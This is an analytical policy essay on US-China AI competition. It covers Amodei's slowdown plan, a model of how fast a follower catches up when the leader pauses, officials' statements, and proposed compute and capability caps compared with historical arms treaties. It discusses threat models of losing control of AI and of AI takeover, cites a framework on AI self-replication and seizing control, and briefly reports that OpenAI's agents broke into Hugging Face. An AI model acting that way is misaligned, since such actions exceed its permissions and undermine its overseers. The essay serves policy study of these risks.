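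Qi's article raises the harder question of whether any American proposal could escape the charge. It treats the companies that want to slow down and the politicians who refuse, such as the House speaker, Mike Johnson, as two sides of one effort to contain China. If slowing down and speeding up both count as containment, changing the pace cannot answer the charge. But Qi's experts have a consistent point that both camps want the United States to stay ahead. Amodei said so in print, and Trump said much the same that weekend when he opposed a slowdown, arguing that whoever won AI would win. A plan that dropped the aim of staying ahead would at least test the experts' sincerity.

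Beijing's reaction to this plan does not show how it would treat a limit that bound American developers first and came without chip controls, because the plan combined self-restraint by American companies with standards written by a group of democracies, a tighter chip embargo, and a promise to stay ahead. The Chinese ministries also had reasons to sound firm that had little to do with the plan. Its author headed a company that Beijing had just accused of smearing China, and the ministries replied within two days, when Xi was about to visit Washington. Despite the sharp words, the two governments agreed later that month to hold a regular AI dialogue.

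OpenAI's September pause is a poor comparison because it included no request to China. Beijing's response to an American government offer that included the first two steps but not chips would be more informative. IFP's recommendation would also separate the issues better than Amodei's sequence of steps does. Under it, Washington would use the bilateral dialogue to write guidelines on rapid AI progress with China from the start, and would prepare ways of verifying them.

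### Why Amodei will not accept a Chinese lead

Amodei's refusal rests on more than commercial interest. He argued that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them and run the same risks of losing control that the slowdown was meant to avoid. Even if those projects escaped the risks, he wrote, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones steered by AI. His company had already given a political reason in May, when Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warned that AI would soon be powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale, and named the Chinese Communist Party as the kind of government that must not get ahead.

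He also worried that if the United States held back a great deal, trusting China to do the same, China could break its word and become dominant. So he wanted either watertight verification or an agreement narrow enough that a betrayal would not threaten anyone's survival. He accepted that China would have the same fears about the United States. The fears are reasonable on both sides, but his answer does not protect both sides equally, because the American lead protects only the Americans against betrayal.

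Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing it. Leading in drones, for example, takes minerals, energy, factories and trained crews as well as the best model. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could make war more likely. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI work, if they thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage. So a lead that gives the United States time to react to cheating also gives China a reason to act before the gap grows.

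Shultz criticises Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". He says Amodei offers no evidence that people in China care less about losing control of AI, and he calls the claim about American companies plainly untrue. OpenAI had disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models that same week. Amodei also admits in his essay that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which supports Shultz's point about American companies.

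Chinese documents are also evidence that Beijing does not ignore the danger. The 2023 initiative says that AI should always remain under human control. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, lists the risk that future systems might gather resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 went furthest, warning of an "intelligence explosion" much like the acceleration that had changed Amodei's mind that summer. It appeared two months after his plan, but nothing suggests that it was a reply. None of these texts proposes that China slow down, and they show little about how carefully Chinese laboratories work. But they make it easier to believe that an agreement at Amodei's second or third level would interest Beijing for its own sake.

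A Chinese researcher can share American companies' fears about AI and still distrust those companies. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on 13 September that within six months or a year AI would probably match his skill at writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on chips. He felt he had to join a "cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He still wanted the best AI to be open and cheap for everybody, and added, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that." Zhang (2026) translates the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* and reports that it spread widely in China. Liu was speaking for himself, but his worry about a few companies holding the best AI would apply to a treaty that let Anthropic and OpenAI keep the strongest models.

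The argument from bargaining power is the weakest part of Amodei's case, because he never says in the September essay what China could do to get the chip controls lifted.

### The second essay

On 30 November, Amodei outlined an American law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and some form of pacing for the frontier as a whole. He welcomed the new channel between the two governments for AI incidents and changed the wording of the third step. In September, he had only asked democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments while taking verification seriously, and had listed chip controls separately, among the ways to protect the American lead. In November, he wrote that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".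 The third step, which needs Beijing's agreement, now included the controls that had angered Beijing.

The speed limit is also hard to reconcile with the rule that American companies may slow only by the size of their lead. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short, and supposes that only six more generations of models may separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Six waits of 14 days would take 84 days, which is within a lead of four to nine months, but six waits of 60 to 90 days would take 12 to 18 months, which is longer than that lead.

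That overstates the loss, because a company's staff and its older models would go on working during each wait. Even so, the legal version could use up the lead unless the lead grew or Chinese developers waited too. Amodei relies on chip controls to increase the lead. A Chinese promise to wait as long would ease the problem more directly, but his November wording rules out the concession on chips that Beijing would probably ask for in return.

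## How long a leader can hold back before it is overtaken

Amodei's rule that American companies may slow down by no more than their lead assumes that each month of delay uses up a month of that lead. That would be right if Chinese developers moved at the same speed whatever the Americans did. But they learn a good deal from American models and methods, and they would have less and less to learn from a leader that had stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how much longer this lets a leader wait. Most of the paper is about a pause agreed between two countries, but it begins with a leader that holds back alone.

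### Own research and diffusion

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can do all the engineering work in machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1. The follower starts six months behind, at −0.0585.

The follower moves up the scale through its own research and through diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so it helps a lot when the follower is far behind but little once the follower has nearly caught up and must rely mostly on its own research.

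If the leader stops and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

T = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a)

Here T is the number of months until the follower catches up, G is the gap on the capability scale when the leader stops, d is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and ln is the natural logarithm. Diffusion contributes dG in the first month, so dG/a is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research in that month.

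In Gan's calibration, the monthly diffusion rate d is 0.1063, the starting gap G is 0.0585, and the follower's own monthly research progress a is 0.0016. Diffusion contributes about 0.0062 in the first month, nearly four times as much as the follower's own research. The follower closes the gap in ln(1 + 3.9)/0.1063, or about 15 months. If it could keep up its starting speed, it would need only seven and a half months. After six months it has closed about 60 percent of the gap, and the other 40 percent takes nearly nine months more.

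In practice, the follower's own research would speed up too. Gan assumes that each side's compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. Better models also make research more productive. With these effects included, the follower catches up in 12 months instead of 15, which is still twice its lag. At the start, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress.

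### Where the twelve months come from

Gan's model assumes the 12-month catch-up. Gan took that figure and the lag from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The forecasting group put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It gave no calculation for the one-year estimate and said it had worked on the proposals for most of a week. Gan then chose the values of a and d that reproduce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up.

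If China would need a year to catch up, the model implies that its progress must depend heavily on American work, but the model cannot confirm the one-year estimate. In the simpler version with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80 percent if it is six and 58 percent if it is eight. Gan calls the inputs a scenario and the 81 percent an implication of the model, not a measurement.

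The follower's own research also has to be very weak. At the same capability and date, Gan's follower does research at 13 percent of the leader's full speed, which is what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would give. That share looks low for China. It might suit one of the country's smaller laboratories, but companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance probably have much more compute.

How quickly the follower catches up depends more on the strength of its own research than on almost anything else in the calculation. Gan keeps the lag at six months and the follower's starting speed unchanged, but attributes more of that speed to its own research. With research at 27 percent of the leader's speed instead of 13, the follower catches up in 9.1 months, and at 42 percent it needs 7.6. A follower that keeps pace without any diffusion needs six months, the same as its lag, so Amodei's rule is exactly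 right for it. A follower that has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind and has nothing to borrow, catches up in 4.4 months. Because all these followers have the same lag, they would look equally far behind on a chart of test scores.

### Changing the lag and the diffusion rate

The table gives the catch-up time when one input changes and the others stay at Gan's values. Gan published the 12 months in the first row and the 15 months in the last column for slower diffusion. The other figures come from solving the same equations with new inputs.

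| What changes | Months, constant own research | Months, own research speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (six-month lag) | 15 | 12 |
| Lag of four months | 12 | 10 |
| Lag of nine months | 17 | 14 |
| Diffusion half as fast | 20 | 15 |
| Diffusion twice as fast | 10 | 9 |
| No diffusion at all | 36 | 20 |

Most estimates put the American lead at four to nine months. Catch-up takes only about a third longer with a nine-month lead than with a four-month one, because diffusion is faster when the gap is wider. If Gan is right about the follower, a leader that stopped would have roughly a year before Chinese models caught up, whether they are four months behind or nine.

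Halving the rate of diffusion would let a leader hold back for about three months longer. Better security against theft and distillation would slow diffusion, and so would keeping the strongest models private. But even a leader that sealed itself off completely could hold back for less than two years before being overtaken, because the follower's own research keeps accelerating.

The convenient assumption that diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap every month may overstate how long the leader can hold back. A company that stops training would probably keep selling its best model, giving its rivals months to distil a model that is no longer improving. If copying quickly closes most of the gap, the slow final stretch shrinks and they catch up sooner. Gan's equation also leaves out skills gained by copying, such as what Chinese engineers learn about training while they do it. Both effects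 would push the true figure below 12 months.

### Slowing without stopping

A leader can also slow down without stopping. Its progress then widens the gap, while diffusion and the follower's own research narrow it, and the gap settles where these balance. If the leader moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, the gap never closes completely, because diffusion fades as the follower catches up.

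For example, if the leader moves at a third of full speed, then with constant speeds and Gan's values the gap shrinks to about 40 percent of its starting size and stays there. The leader stays ahead, but if it later had to stop, the follower would catch up in about nine months instead of 15. So one drawback of going slowly is that the leader can stop for less time later without being overtaken.

To avoid being overtaken, the leader has to match only the speed of the follower's own research, which is 13.1 percent of the leader's full speed. Doubling research speed takes four times the compute, so the leader needs 0.131 squared, or 1.7 percent, of the compute it would use at full speed. Gan assumes that full speed uses half of all compute, which makes the minimum about 0.86 percent of the total. If the leader spends only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

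A leader should not plan to stay at the floor. With a share of 0.85 percent, the leader takes almost 47 months to finish, by which time the follower has caught up. Along the way, the time the follower needs to catch up shrinks almost to nothing, so the leader would have no time to react to a surprise. The floor also rises quickly if the follower is stronger than Gan supposes. If the follower's research runs at 42 percent of the leader's speed, the same arithmetic gives a floor of about 9 percent.

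A leader that is overtaken can still win the race. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader stops for three years and the follower passes it after 12 months. The leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because its stock of chips kept growing during the pause and the follower had nobody to copy once it was ahead. That would be little comfort to the US government, since China would have had the better AI for two years and could have used it. But the scenario does suggest that a leader can recover from a short pause. In the model, a leader that returns to full speed after a few months regains the ground it lost because it is faster than the follower.

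### Domestic rules that can backfire

When a government slows its companies, the rule it uses matters as well as how much it slows them. Gan estimates that if both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a loss of control over AI or a similar disaster, is 80 percent during the climb from 0 to 1. In that estimate, 67 points come from the leader's AI and 13 from the follower's.

A monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader slow down whenever the danger gets too high. The ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe from the leader alone from 75 percent to 65, but with the follower racing, the global chance rises from 80 percent to 97. Another rule, which lets companies use only models of a certain age for AI research, cuts the leader's risk to 68 percent but raises the global risk to 87.

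Both rules cause most of their delay late, when models are strongest and most dangerous. The leader spends longer near the top of the scale, which lets the unrestrained follower catch up, and the follower's systems are poorly secured. Rules that fix how much compute goes to research do better because they spread the delay over the whole scale. Gan gets 41 percent when 5 percent of compute goes to research and 25 percent to safety. A 12-month halt, with the freed compute going to safety research, gives 29 percent. If the companies spend those 12 months serving customers instead, the figure is 71 percent and the follower overtakes the leader.

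This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's advice. The group thinks a risk ceiling would be the best regime if competent assessors ran it, partly because it delays the late stages, when the group considers extra time most valuable. But Gan's follower can easily steal or distil models, and the group concedes that extra time at lower capability levels may be better when rivals can do that.

These percentages depend more on one assumption than on any of the rules. Gan supposes that once either country reaches the top of the scale, the danger from both ends, for instance because the winner stops the other. Without that assumption, the follower finishes its own dangerous climb, and the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent in the race, 99 percent with the ceiling and 94 percent even with the 12-month halt. The starting figure of 75 percent for the leader alone came from the AI Futures Project,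 which gave it "for the sake of example". The figures of 97 and 87 percent are therefore not forecasts, but late-acting rules could plausibly backfire, and a government should check for this.

### What American officials say about slowing down

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He also rejected an international agency to regulate AI, but he supported independent auditors and more transparency from developers, which is close to the first step of Amodei's plan.

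Treasury Secretary Bessent had been making the argument for longer. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he went further, saying that if the Chinese "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

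Both men nevertheless said that companies were free to slow down by themselves. Bessent told CNBC that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to", but that the government would not take over their legal liability, as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. This is hard to reconcile with the fear of losing the edge, since China would gain the same ground whether a law or a board of directors had ordered the pause. The two positions are consistent if Johnson and Bessent expect only one or two companies to hold back. The national lead depends on whichever American company is furthest ahead, so it survives a pause at OpenAI as long as Google and the others carry on, whereas a moratorium would stop all of them at once.

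Bessent told Congress on 15 September that Chinese firms distil American closed models, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026). If he is right, much of China's speed depends on America's, and a halt in the United States would slow China down too. Gan's 81 percent is a strong form of the same claim. Bessent's remedy, more American open-source models, might backfire, because a strong model that anyone can download is easier to learn from than one behind a paid service.

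His position on slowing down had not changed by November. In New York that month he outlined the dialogue with Beijing, which includes exchanges on testing models but no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The emergency notification system that Brown (2026) described in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* is similar, and neither measure reduces the United States' lead.

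McBride and Thierer (2025) make the officials' case at greater length in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published on the legal site Lawfare in January. They argue that if the United States accepts limits, other nations will use them "to either catch up or potentially even race ahead". They think authoritarian states are unlikely to join such an agreement, and that states cheat on treaties when their security or prosperity is threatened. They also doubt that anyone could verify compliance. Nuclear weapons need rare and bulky parts that inspectors can look for, whereas checking an AI model would mean inspecting the code and data that companies guard most closely. They favour dialogue with other countries but think it would be foolish for Washington to restrict itself.

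Their point about checking is strong and bears on any agreement with China. Their claim about catching up is hasty, because a follower can catch up without overtaking. In Gan's model, a leader that slows down is overtaken only if it drops below the speed of the follower's own research. They also wrote 18 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and described the fears behind AI safety treaties as largely overblown. A reader who shares that view will see no benefit that justifies even a small loss of lead.

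### What a lead is worth if nobody controls the AI

The usual reply to Johnson and Bessent is that being first to build a system does not help much if the builder cannot control it. The AI Futures Project illustrates this by supposing a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if American companies go at full speed from automated coding to AI that outclasses the best human experts. It thinks good risk rules could bring that down to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

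A government can use these figures to estimate how much risk of being overtaken it should accept. Suppose it considers defeat by China as bad as an AI takeover, as Bessent's remark implies, and racing is certain to keep the lead. Racing then ends well 25 percent of the time. The slower course ends well 60 percent of the time if China does not overtake, so it is the better choice if the chance of China overtaking is below about 58 percent (0.60 × 0.42 ≈ 0.25).

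A smaller danger justifies a much shorter pause. When Bessent refused to take on the laboratories' liability, he imagined an employee warning of a 10 percent chance of extinction. If slowing down cut that risk in the same proportion, to a little over 5 percent, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of China overtaking stayed below about 5 percent. Someone who believes the 75 percent estimate can therefore accept a pause of many months, but someone who believes the 10 percent estimate should accept almost none. The officials and their critics probably disagree mostly about the size of the danger, and only a little about how fast China would catch up.

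The AI Futures Project adds that racing may not preserve the lead either. American companies are far from secure against a foreign intelligence service, so China might obtain a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. Slowing down and using the time to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters. The group also notes that Washington could speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. To do that, it would have to notice in time and still have enough of a lead to respond.

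None of this deals with the danger from the follower's AI. In Gan's 12-month halt, the best of the unilateral options, the leader's systems account for 19 of the 29 points of catastrophe risk and the follower's for 10. With the gentler rule that leaves 5 percent of compute for research, the follower's systems account for 31 of the 41 points, because the leader's delay gives them more time to go wrong.

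## Identical caps and what they leave unequal

A single limit for both states would restrain the follower as well as the leader, and because it is the same for both, it also seems a good answer to the charge of containment. How good depends mostly on how high the limit is relative to the models each state has already trained.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The fullest draft of an identical cap appeared in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian organisation that expects a superintelligence built with present methods to lead to catastrophe.

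Under the draft, nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the run. Smaller runs need no permission. The ban starts slightly below the compute used to train strong models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because Scher and colleagues did not expect models below that size to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time.

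The draft sets a separate limit for existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. No treaty could stop people from using those, but a government can stop companies from improving them much, so the draft caps further training of any existing model at 10²³ FLOP.

The chip rules let each side check the other. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a facility that inspectors monitor. A cluster of 16 would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hidden one could make only slow progress. Sales of AI chips between members would be presumed approved, which would undo much of the American embargo on China, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both governments.

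The draft also limits research, since better methods could make up for smaller training runs. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement's technical body could restrict or ban work on training methods that greatly raise the abilities of general-purpose models or reduce the compute they need. It could do the same for work on training spread over many sites and on more efficient AI chips. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

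The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. China would therefore have a veto from the start, which is a better answer than anything in Amodei's plan to the complaint that the leaders write the rules. Other countries would get a worse deal. If they joined, they would live under limits that the two governments could change without them, and if they stayed out, members would stop selling them chips. India or France could fairly accuse the United States and China together of containment. The agreement would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades.

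The 10²⁴ ban goes back to at least 2023, when Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a much shorter treaty for a global compute cap. Above a second threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have had to show that they followed safeguards. The draft relied on states to report their own large stocks of chips, left the inspecting agency to later negotiations, and put no limits on research.

A later variant restrains developers only once somebody judges a model too dangerous. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose that developers above a compute threshold submit to audits of their models, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. The rule is the same for everyone but would probably stop the leader first, because the strongest models tend to be the riskiest. A trailing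 state would want to know who judges the risks. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. They also concede that today's tests cannot certify a model as safe, so a pause would rest on a judgement that the paused developer could easily dispute.

### One cap in three positions

Scholefield and colleagues found proposed treaty thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the choice of threshold matters a good deal for how the states rank. Suppose the leading state's largest training run so far took 10²⁶ FLOP, the trailing state's took 10²⁵, and each state's largest run grows fourfold a year, close to the rate that Epoch AI estimated for frontier models in 2024. The table shows the effect of the same kind of cap at three heights.

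| Cap | Leading state | Trailing state | Gap in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP, above both | Grows for 20 months, then stops | Grows for 40 months, then stops | Tenfold until month 20, gone by month 40 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between them | Must train smaller models at once, keeps its old one | Grows for nine or ten months, then stops | Shrinks from tenfold to about threefold |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, below both | Must train smaller models at once, keeps its old one | Must train smaller models at once, keeps its old one | Stays tenfold |

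A cap set above both states' current training runs restrains neither on the day they sign. The leader reaches it first and waits there while the follower closes the gap, so the cap binds the leader first even though it names no country. The same cap stops the follower once its own runs reach it. The leader gives up its future lead, since without the cap it would have been training with 10²⁸ FLOP by month 40. The follower gives up nothing until then. But the cap does nothing for the first 20 months, so it may be useless to somebody worried about the next two years.

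When the cap falls between the compute the leader and the follower use, it at first restricts only the leader. The follower can scale up to the cap, but the leader keeps its old model, which took three times more compute than the cap allows, so the follower can't match that model through compute alone. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a training run at the cap would match the old model after about 13 months. From then on, any difference between the leader and the follower would come from better data and algorithms.

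A trailing state has most reason to call a cap containment when it is set below both states' existing models. Both states keep the models they have, but at least for a while the follower can't catch up and the leader can't pull further ahead. If algorithms keep improving at the same threefold rate, runs at 10²⁴ FLOP would match the follower's old model after about two years and the leader's after a little over four, and the two states would be level again. MIRI's research limits are meant to prevent that improvement, so they would make the cap safer but also preserve the leader's advantage for longer.

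MIRI's cap belongs in the bottom row, since even Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times as much compute as the cap allows. A treaty drafted by the researcher Tolga Bilge would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which falls between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5. Under that treaty, Moonshot could have increased its training compute about sixfold before reaching the limit, while OpenAI could not have trained another model with as much compute as GPT-5.

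The order is reversed for the leader's safety. The leader has the most time to react to a breakout when the cap is below both states' current capabilities and it keeps its whole lead, and the least when the cap is above both and the follower has caught up. Scher and colleagues still count the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own plan, though a Chinese negotiator might answer that the plan preserves it. Whether the lead survives depends on whether one counts today's better models, which the Americans would keep, or the larger lead that their chips and researchers might have brought them later, which they would lose.

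### What stays unequal under an equal limit

The most obvious inequality is in existing models. Under MIRI's draft, both states may use up to 10²³ FLOP to improve an old model, but the leader starts from a better one. Open models add to the difference, because American companies can download the strong Chinese ones, whereas the best American models are available only as paid services. If training stopped, the United States could make full use of both countries' models, but China could not.

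Barnett (2026), who also works at MIRI, explains in *The Closing Window* why a treaty could not fix this by making the leader delete its best models. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone, so even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to another.

A training cap also doesn't limit the chips used to run models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, Barnett notes, but a handful can run it afterwards. The number of chips a country owns therefore determines how many copies it can run. Suppose the leader has a million chips, the follower has 100,000, and each uses half of them for training. If large training runs stop and both move those chips to running models, the leader goes from 500,000 to a million and the follower from 50,000 to 100,000. The ratio is still ten to one, but the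 leader's advantage has doubled from 450,000 chips to 900,000. Models that reason at length also tend to do better when they run for longer, so extra chips can improve answers as well as increase their number. A trailing state therefore has an obvious reason to bargain over chip stocks.

Better algorithms, unlike models and chips, weaken the cap itself. According to Barnett, estimates of how fast they reduce the compute needed for a given ability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Training a model as good as GPT-5 took about 66 times more compute than MIRI's limit allows. Developers could legally train an equally capable model in a little under four years if algorithms kept improving at the slow rate, and in about one year at the fast rate. Nobody could know at signing whether the cap would prevent this for one year or for several.

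The parties could keep lowering the cap. To hold ability constant at the slow rate, they would have to lower the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to about 10²², where the draft now starts to require only approval, within four years. At the fast rate, they would have to do so in about 13 months. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower the threshold in an emergency, but only for 30 days, after which Washington and Beijing would both have to agree. The country with the better algorithms would gain from leaving the cap alone and could veto the change.

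Small clusters also become a problem. Sixteen H100s would need 200 years to perform the 10²⁶ FLOP of a large 2025 training run. After two years of sixtyfold progress a year, they could train an equally able model in about three weeks, and inspectors do not monitor clusters of that size. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Progress could also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

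MIRI's answer is to restrict the research, and Barnett agrees that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need something like it. Checking on researchers is harder than checking on data centres, but only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Intelligence services could interview them and notice if some disappeared to join a secret programme. Barnett's plan gets much weaker if AI can do the research itself, and the speed-up that alarmed Amodei in the summer of 2026 suggests that it increasingly can.

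Equal duties can also expose the two sides unequally. Both must show their training code and data to inspectors from the other country, and the side with better methods, probably the United States, has more to lose. The draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the building, but they could still remember the methods they saw. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak secrets.

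### Battleships and the 5:5:3 ratio

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as proof that states will accept limits below what they already have. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, built or under construction, which was more than he asked of Britain or Japan. The treaty then set unequal limits on the total tonnage of these ships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy could each keep 175,000.

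Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total instead of 60. The difference mattered because Japanese planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would need to be 1.5 times the size of their own. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 percent and 1.67 times at 60 percent. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew that the delegation would settle for 60. In return for accepting 60 percent, Japan won a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

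Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, accepted the ratio because he thought Japan would lose a shipbuilding race with a much richer country. This was a sound judgement, and a trailing state might make the same one about AI chips. Other officers saw the ratio as an insult. The delegation's naval adviser, Katō Kanji, thought a sovereign country had a right to parity and campaigned against the limits for years. By 1934 Japan was demanding a "common upper limit", one total for every navy. When the Americans and British refused, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

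The two governments refused because they had to defend several oceans and Japan mainly had to defend one. Equal fleets would have left Japan stronger in the waters where a war would probably start. Japan, the trailing state, had asked for an identical cap on grounds of fairness, but the leading states thought its effects would be unfair to them. An American negotiator could make a similar objection to identical AI caps if China had more factories, drones and electricity to combine with an equally good model.

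The treaty also contained identical caps, which resemble the MIRI draft more closely than the ratio does. No battleship of any navy could exceed 35,000 tons. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP also applies to each training run and leaves the number of runs open. A state with ten times the chips could train ten times as many models at the limit, try more ideas, and keep the best. The negotiators of 1922 saw that capping the size of each ship was not enough and added national totals, but any total for AI compute would again raise the question of whose should be larger.

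### Missiles and an equal zero

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set the same end point for two states with very different arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union, which was ahead in this class of weapon, destroyed 1,846, more than twice as many as the United States, which destroyed 846.

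Soviet leaders disliked the idea at first. When Ronald Reagan proposed it in 1981, they would have had to give up hundreds of missiles already in place in exchange for American ones not yet deployed in Europe. They walked out of the talks in 1983 when the American missiles began to arrive. By 1987 those missiles could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the arms race. The leader accepted an unequal sacrifice because the follower had nearly caught up and the result made both safer.

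The INF Treaty's limit of zero left neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ahead in the ground-launched missiles it banned. But it did not cover missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, where the United States was strong, and it did not count the British and French arsenals. A cap on AI training would similarly leave out chips and existing models.

The AI equivalent of an equal zero would be for both states to give up every model above the cap. The United States would lose more, as the Soviet Union did, and the ranking would nearly disappear. This would answer a trailing state's containment objection better than any cap on future training, but neither side could verify it. Inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed and count the ones that remained, but Barnett's point about deletion means that they could do nothing comparable with a file.

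### Limits on capability

A cap on capability would deal with the problem of improving algorithms, because a model that is twice as good for the same compute would reach the limit sooner. OpenAI proposed such a cap in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026. Downes (2026), a commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold.

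The yardstick comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. After pretraining, OpenAI measures the loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

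Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of almost exactly 2. He wants companies to agree not to cross a limit until people can understand and monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Neither he nor Altman and Brockman gave a number for the first limit. It is also hard to predict when it would bind. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February. A model at 0.76 would be roughly five to six months from Pachocki's range at the new rate and about three years from it at the old one.

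A limit set ahead of today's best models would be like the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in the example. American companies would reach it first and wait. If the condition for raising the limit is a published research result, it rises for everybody. If each developer has to show its own safeguards, the leader can start the paperwork first and may be allowed past the limit before the follower reaches it, which would restore the old ranking. Downes is blunter about limits that move, and calls the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

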